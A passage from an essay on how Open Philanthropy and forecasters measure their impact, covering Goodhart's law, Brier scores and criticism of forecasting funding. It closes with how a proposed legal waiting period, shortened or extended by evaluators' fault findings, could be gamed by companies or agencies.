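These methods all reward attention to what people can measure. Prieto said he was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it, because Open Philanthropy's staff both choose their predictions and score them. An average Brier score gives a question about a press officer's job the same weight as one about an act of Congress. A strategist can also improve her average by adding easy questions, from which she learns nothing.

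A reader of the study suggested that someone else should choose the questions after reading the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy was already trying this, but found that outsiders needed a lot of confidential background before they could ask useful questions.

A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold makes a broader complaint in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. The forecaster argues that forecasting feels productive because it is enjoyable and produces winners, but that after nearly $100 million of charitable funding, hardly anyone can point to a decision it improved. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed important decisions at government agencies and AI companies, but that most of the details were confidential. Another reader objected that informing a decision isn't the same as improving it.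 Forecasters thus have as much trouble showing their effects as the strategists they hope to help. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its dedicated forecasting fund in March 2026, though it still pays for some forecasting work and its grantmakers still record predictions.

The wait would face the same pressure. If the law shortened waits whenever evaluators found few faults after day 14, a company would benefit from keeping quiet about its subtler faults until day 61. An agency that wanted a bigger budget could exaggerate small faults to get it. Outside judges and fixed definitions would make both harder. Congress could also require the agency to publish its three figures with a written argument for how they bear on the risk of catastrophe, and have opponents of the wait grade that argument.
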